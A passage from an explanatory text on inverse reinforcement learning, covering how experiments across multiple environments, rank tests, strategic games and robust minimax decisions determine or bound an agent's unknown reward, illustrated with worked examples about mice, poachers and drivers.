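| Experiment | Chance of A in the gamble | Agent's choice in B | Remaining range for R(B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | Stays | 0.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | Stays | 0.75 to 1 |
| 3 | 0.875 | Stays | 0.875 to 1 |
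| 4 | 0.9375 | Gambles | 0.875 to 0.9375 |
| 5 | 0.90625 | Gambles | 0.875 to 0.90625 |

The midpoint of the last range is 0.891, which can't be wrong by more than 0.016.

The learner can run this search for all remaining states at once, with a different p in each, so the number of experiments grows only as log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the largest error it will accept. For 100 states and an error of at most 0.01, it needs 20 experiments, with seven to find the best state, seven to find the worst and six for the gambles. For a million states and the same error limit, it needs 46.

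Two actions in each experiment are enough because the learner can give them new effects every time.

The search is much less reliable if the agent isn't a perfect maximiser. If the agent takes the first gamble by mistake, the learner concludes that B is worth at most 0.5, and every later experiment pushes the estimate towards 0.5. Attitudes to risk can also mislead the learner. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that most work on IRL assumes agents are risk-neutral, although people often aren't. Someone who treats a chance p as if it were p² will leave a state worth 0.5 only when p is above 0.71, so the learner will infer a reward of 0.71. An agent that minimises −R makes the same choices in all of these experiments as one that maximises R, so the learner would mistake the agent's worst state for its best.

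### When the experimenter can only move walls

A psychologist can rebuild a maze but can't make a single step to the left carry a mouse to the far corner. Amin and Singh therefore also consider a learner that must choose from a limited list of environments. Even trying all of them may not reveal the whole reward, so the learner tries to use few experiments to shrink the set of rewards consistent with the observed behavior as much as possible.

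Their method is greedy. For each environment on the list, it finds the least informative response the agent could give, then picks the environment where that response removes the most volume from the consistent set. If the best plan is guaranteed to remove a certain volume in n experiments, the greedy method comes within ε of that volume in n × ln(V/ε) experiments, where V is the starting volume. For a shortfall of at most 1% of V, it needs about 4.6 times as many experiments as the best plan. The proof depends on diminishing returns. Postponing an experiment never makes it more informative, because any reward it would rule out later was already there to rule out earlier.

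However, a small volume doesn't guarantee a good reward estimate for every state, because a set of rewards can be very thin in most directions and long in one.

Amin and Singh tested the greedy method on the 10 × 10 grids described earlier, where rewards run from 0 to 10 and the best single maze left an error of more than 5. They compared it with two ways of picking mazes at random, using their extended maximum-margin rule to select the final reward from several mazes. They averaged the results over 20 simulations. After 25 mazes, the largest error on any square was 0.27 for the greedy method and 0.97 for the better random method, a level the greedy method had reached after 16 mazes.

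This difference matters because an error of 0.97 is large enough to confuse a square worth 1 with an empty one, while an error of 0.27 is not. The random methods also seemed to stop improving, perhaps because typical random mazes provided no further information. The greedy method might have done better with more computing power, since it considered only ten mazes in each round and estimated volumes from 1,000 sampled rewards. But an experimenter with enough control to redirect every action would need only 20 experiments to reduce the error to 0.1 on the same scale.

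### Two environments may be enough

Observing a softmax agent in one environment leaves a potential term in its reward undetermined. Cao and colleagues show that observing the agent in a second environment can determine that term, even if nobody designed the environment for this purpose.

They call two environments value-distinguishing if the equation

w(s) − γE[w(s′) | s, a] = w̃(s) − γ̃Ẽ[w̃(s′) | s, a]

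can hold for every state and action only when w or w̃ is constant. Here w and w̃ are functions of the state, and the tilde marks the second environment's discount factor and averages. Each side of the equation is a shaping term in its own environment. The condition therefore means that, apart from adding a constant, no change to the reward is invisible in both. If it holds, two softmax agents with the same reward reveal that reward up to a constant. One agent observed in both environments would do just as well.

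We can try this on the agent from the earlier examples, whose real rewards are 0, −0.9, 0.1 and 1 for x-stay, x-switch, y-stay and y-switch. With a discount factor of 0.9 and λ = 1, it chose both actions equally often in each state. With the same rewards but a discount factor of 0.5, it stays at x 60% of the time and switches at y 60% of the time.

The first agent's behaviour implies that staying at x beats switching by 0.9Δ, and that staying at y beats staying at x by 0.1Δ, where Δ is the unknown gap between its values for y and x. The second agent's behaviour implies that the same two differences are 0.4 + 0.5Δ̃ and −0.4 + 0.5Δ̃, where Δ̃ is its own value gap. Setting these equal gives

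0.9Δ = 0.4 + 0.5Δ̃ and 0.1Δ = −0.4 + 0.5Δ̃

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives Δ = 1, and the learner can work out all four rewards up to a constant. An experimenter who has only the more patient agent could get the same result by ending the session with probability 4/9 after each step, since 0.9 × 5/9 = 0.5.

Amin and Singh's learner needs more than two environments because an optimal agent's choices show only which option is better, while a softmax agent's choice probabilities directly show the size of its preference. The softmax learner also handles rewards that depend on actions and recovers the reward's scale, but it requires a known λ and accurate probability estimates.

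That can be hard if the two environments are similar. If the second agent's discount factor were 0.89 instead of 0.5, it would stay at x 50.25% of the time. Distinguishing this from 50% by two standard errors would take about 160,000 observed choices, compared with about 100 for the agent that stays 60% of the time. Cao and colleagues point out that the answer's reliability depends mainly on how sensitive the equations are to errors of this kind.

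### Checking whether the environments differ enough

*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns the condition into a matrix rank test that a computer can easily run. For each action a, the matrix I − γP_a for the first environment is placed beside the corresponding matrix for the second, and these pairs are stacked for all actions. With n states, the stacked matrix has 2n columns, one for each state's unknown value in each environment. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when this matrix has rank 2n − 1, which is one less than full column rank because of that constant.

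Each action adds n rows to the matrix and no columns. A single action gives a rank of at most n, which is too low if there is more than one state, but two actions can be enough. A grid of 100 squares with five moves gives 500 equations for 200 unknown values. The extra equations let the learner test its assumptions, because if the two agents don't share a reward, there will usually be no solution.

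If the agents differ only in their discount factors, the condition is the same as the one for identifying a state-only reward from a single agent. The mouse's ordinary cage meets this condition, but a cage where every action leads to the other chamber does not. Small differences in transitions can also be enough. Rolland and colleagues tested a 100-square grid where moves went astray 40% of the time for one agent and 20% for the other. The condition held, and they recovered an action-dependent reward up to a constant.

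In practice the learner has to estimate the transition tables, and small errors can raise the rank of a matrix that should fail the test, so that it passes. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a stricter version of the test, which requires the matrix to pass by a margin that grows with the estimation error.

### What no number of experts can reveal

Sometimes no number of environments is enough to identify the reward. Suppose a mouse enjoys warm days but can't affect the temperature. It gets the same bonus for warmth whatever it does, so the bonus has no effect on its choices. Rolland and colleagues prove that if any part of the state changes independently of the agent's actions and the rest of the state, then observing any number of experts won't identify the reward. This is true even if the temperature follows a different pattern in each environment. Such variables are common in economics,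 where a firm might face changing demand or share prices that it can't control.

A learner that cannot recover the reward may still be able to predict behaviour. Rolland and colleagues prove that a reward learned in two environments always leads to the optimal policy in a third if and only if watching an expert in the third would give the learner no further information about the reward. They tested this on a grid with wind that pushes the agent one square in a random direction. After the learner had observed four experts, each under a different wind pattern, a fifth added no information about the reward. The learner still didn't know the reward, but the one it had chosen produced the optimal policy under a new wind pattern.

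They also studied a model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies on its own. With two levels of volatility, the matrix had a rank of 552, well short of the 799 needed, but the learner could still predict the firm's behaviour in a much more volatile environment. When the learner also knew that the reward was a weighted sum of output, remaining capital and investment, it could identify the reward exactly, including the constant.

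Whether we need to know about the mouse's bonus for warmth depends on what we can do. We need to know about it if we are deciding whether to heat the cage, but not if we only want to predict where the mouse will go.

### Learning from an opponent

In a game, each player's strategy is part of the other's environment. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) studies a leader who commits to a strategy and a follower who responds with softmax choices. The leader knows its own reward and wants to learn the follower's so that it can choose a better strategy.

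Suppose rangers patrol one of two sites each day, and a poacher chooses a site after learning how often they patrol each one. One kind of poacher avoids rangers and has a reward of −1 for meeting them. Another kind follows them, because rangers guard the places with the most animals, and has a reward of 1 for meeting them. Rangers who want to keep poachers away from the northern site need to know which kind they face. If the rangers divide their time equally, both kinds visit each site half the time, so no number of observations can distinguish a reward from its negative, as with any softmax agent that chooses evenly. If the rangers switch to patrolling only the northern site, the first kind goes there 27% of the time and the second kind 73% (with λ = 1).

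In this example, almost any other fixed patrol would have revealed the difference. Bergerault and colleagues prove that this isn't always so by constructing a game where no fixed strategy lets the leader guarantee a good result, even with unlimited data. A fixed strategy shows only the follower's average reward for each action against that strategy, and different rewards can have the same averages.

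In their solution, the leader deliberately varies its strategy. After each response, it finds the reward that best fits all the responses so far, then chooses the strategy whose response should most reduce its remaining uncertainty. The leader's expected loss from using the learned reward falls in proportion to 1/√K after K observations, so halving the loss takes about four times as much data. No method can improve on this rate in the worst case, except by logarithmic factors.

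The guarantee requires a warm-up period whose length grows exponentially with the strength of the follower's preferences relative to its noise, though the method can run without one. The guarantee also assumes that the follower's reward is a weighted sum of known features. In simulations of patrols against poachers, the active method roughly matched or beat all alternatives, including some that could observe players already following equilibrium strategies.

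The follower in this model responds honestly in every round. A real poacher who realised that the rangers were learning might visit an unattractive site for a while to mislead them, just as the agent in Newcomb's problem might two-box to influence a learner. Bergerault and colleagues also consider only one-step games and leave games that unfold over many states as an open problem.

### When is the remaining ambiguity harmless?

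A learner doesn't always need to narrow the consistent set to one reward. In Skalse and colleagues' analysis, the data are sufficient for a particular use if any two rewards that would produce the same data also lead to the same result in that use. For example, if the learner only wants an optimal policy, it doesn't matter whether the reward is R or 2R.

By the same reasoning, if two rewards produce the same Q values, the learner can't distinguish them by any further calculation from those values.

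The table compares three kinds of data, assuming an unlimited amount of each and a correct model of choice. A trajectory is a complete record of the states and actions in one run. The last column applies when the discount factor stays the same and no new transitions become possible.

| Data | What stays unknown | Enough to find an optimal policy in the same environment? | Enough if transition probabilities change? |
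|---|---|---|---|
| Choices of an optimal agent | Any change to the reward that leaves the same actions optimal | Yes | Not in general |
| Choices of a softmax agent | Shaping, and changes that preserve each action's average reward | Yes | Not in general |
| Noisy comparisons of trajectories | Shaping with the same potential at every starting state, and rewards for transitions that can't occur | Yes | Yes |

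The result for optimal agents assumes that an agent with several equally good actions uses all of them. An indifferent agent would then reveal its indifference by acting at random. Without that assumption, experiments could not rule out a constant reward, and a machine that relied on that reward could choose any policy.

The last two kinds of data are equally good for finding the best policy in the original environment, but not always in a new one. Suppose a lever gives a mouse cheese half the time and a nut half the time. The mouse values cheese at 1 and nuts at 0, so pulling the lever is worth 0.5 on average. A mouse with the opposite tastes would pull it equally often. The learner can't tell from their choices which mouse it is observing, and it doesn't need to as long as the lever stays the same.

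If someone adjusts the lever to give cheese 90% of the time, a pull is worth 0.9 to the first mouse and 0.1 to the second, so the learner can no longer tell whether the mouse would want to pull it. Comparing trajectories avoids this problem because it separates the outcomes. If the learner could find out whether the mouse prefers a run where it got cheese to one where it got a nut, it would know how to value the new lever.

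Comparisons of trajectories also leave some rewards undetermined. If the lever has never given a raisin, no trajectory that the mouse could experience includes one, so the learner's reward for raisins could be anything. This matters only if someone later puts raisins in the machine, because the learner may then value them wrongly.

### Acting on the whole consistent set

The test that Skalse and colleagues propose has only two possible answers. It counts the ambiguity as a problem even if the worst mistake would cost almost nothing. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, measure how much the learner could lose. For each candidate reward r and each possible decision x, they define a loss L(r, x), which is what x would cost if r were the true reward. They then choose the decision that minimises

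max L(r, x)

where the maximum runs over every r in the consistent set. This is the decision with the smallest worst-case loss. If the true reward is in the set, the real loss can't be any larger.

Suppose an agent always picks room A, which is worth 1. The learner knows only that rooms B and C are each worth between 0 and 1. Room A then closes, and a machine has to choose for the agent. It can send the agent to B, send it to C, toss a coin between them, or reopen A, which yields 0.7 after a penalty of 0.3.

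| Machine's decision | Worst case | Loss in that case |
|---|---|---|
| B | B is worth 0 and C is worth 1 | 1 |
| Coin toss between B and C | Both are worth 0 | 0.7 |
| Reopen A | B or C is worth 1 | 0.3 |

The robust decision is to reopen A. This might not be the best choice, but it falls short of the best by at most 0.3. If A could not be reopened, the machine's best option would be to toss the coin, with a worst-case loss of 0.5. So the machine's own action set matters too, because an option with a known value can protect the agent even though it reveals nothing more about the agent's preferences.

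Lazzati and Metelli contrast this approach with the usual one, where the learner picks an arbitrary reward that fits and acts as if it were true. In their example, a learner has to estimate how strongly Alice prefers one way of driving along a three-lane road to a second. Her preference depends on which objects she passes, and these differ between lanes. The rewards that fit the learner's one demonstration and five comparisons put the strength of her preference anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02, where a negative number means that she prefers the second way.

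The robust estimate is the midpoint, 0.2, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. An arbitrary choice from the range could be wrong by as much as 1.64. Alice's real preference is 0.39, so the robust estimate is fairly close. But the range includes zero, so it doesn't show which way of driving she prefers. The large worst-case error shows that the learner needs more evidence before acting on the estimate.

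When the learner has to output a reward rather than a decision, the robust answer may lie outside the consistent set. If only R and −R remained, for example, the reward that minimised the largest distance to either would be zero everywhere. A constant reward can therefore be a sensible compromise even when the learner knows that the agent isn't indifferent.

For estimating preferences between two policies, Lazzati and Metelli also provide an algorithm that works with limited data. With high probability, its loss is at most ε above the smallest worst-case loss that the feedback allows, and it estimates that worst-case loss to within ε. The data it needs grows with 1/ε², so halving ε takes about four times as much. The proof requires at least one reward to satisfy all the evidence by some margin. The comparisons therefore can't contradict each other, and the learner has to allow each demonstrator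 to fall short of optimal by some amount.

The guarantee holds only if the consistent set contains the true reward. In the canteen example, a learner that assumed optimal choice and the wrong menu was left with only −R. A robust machine that relied on this set and could serve any of the three lunches would serve the worst one and calculate a worst-case loss of zero.
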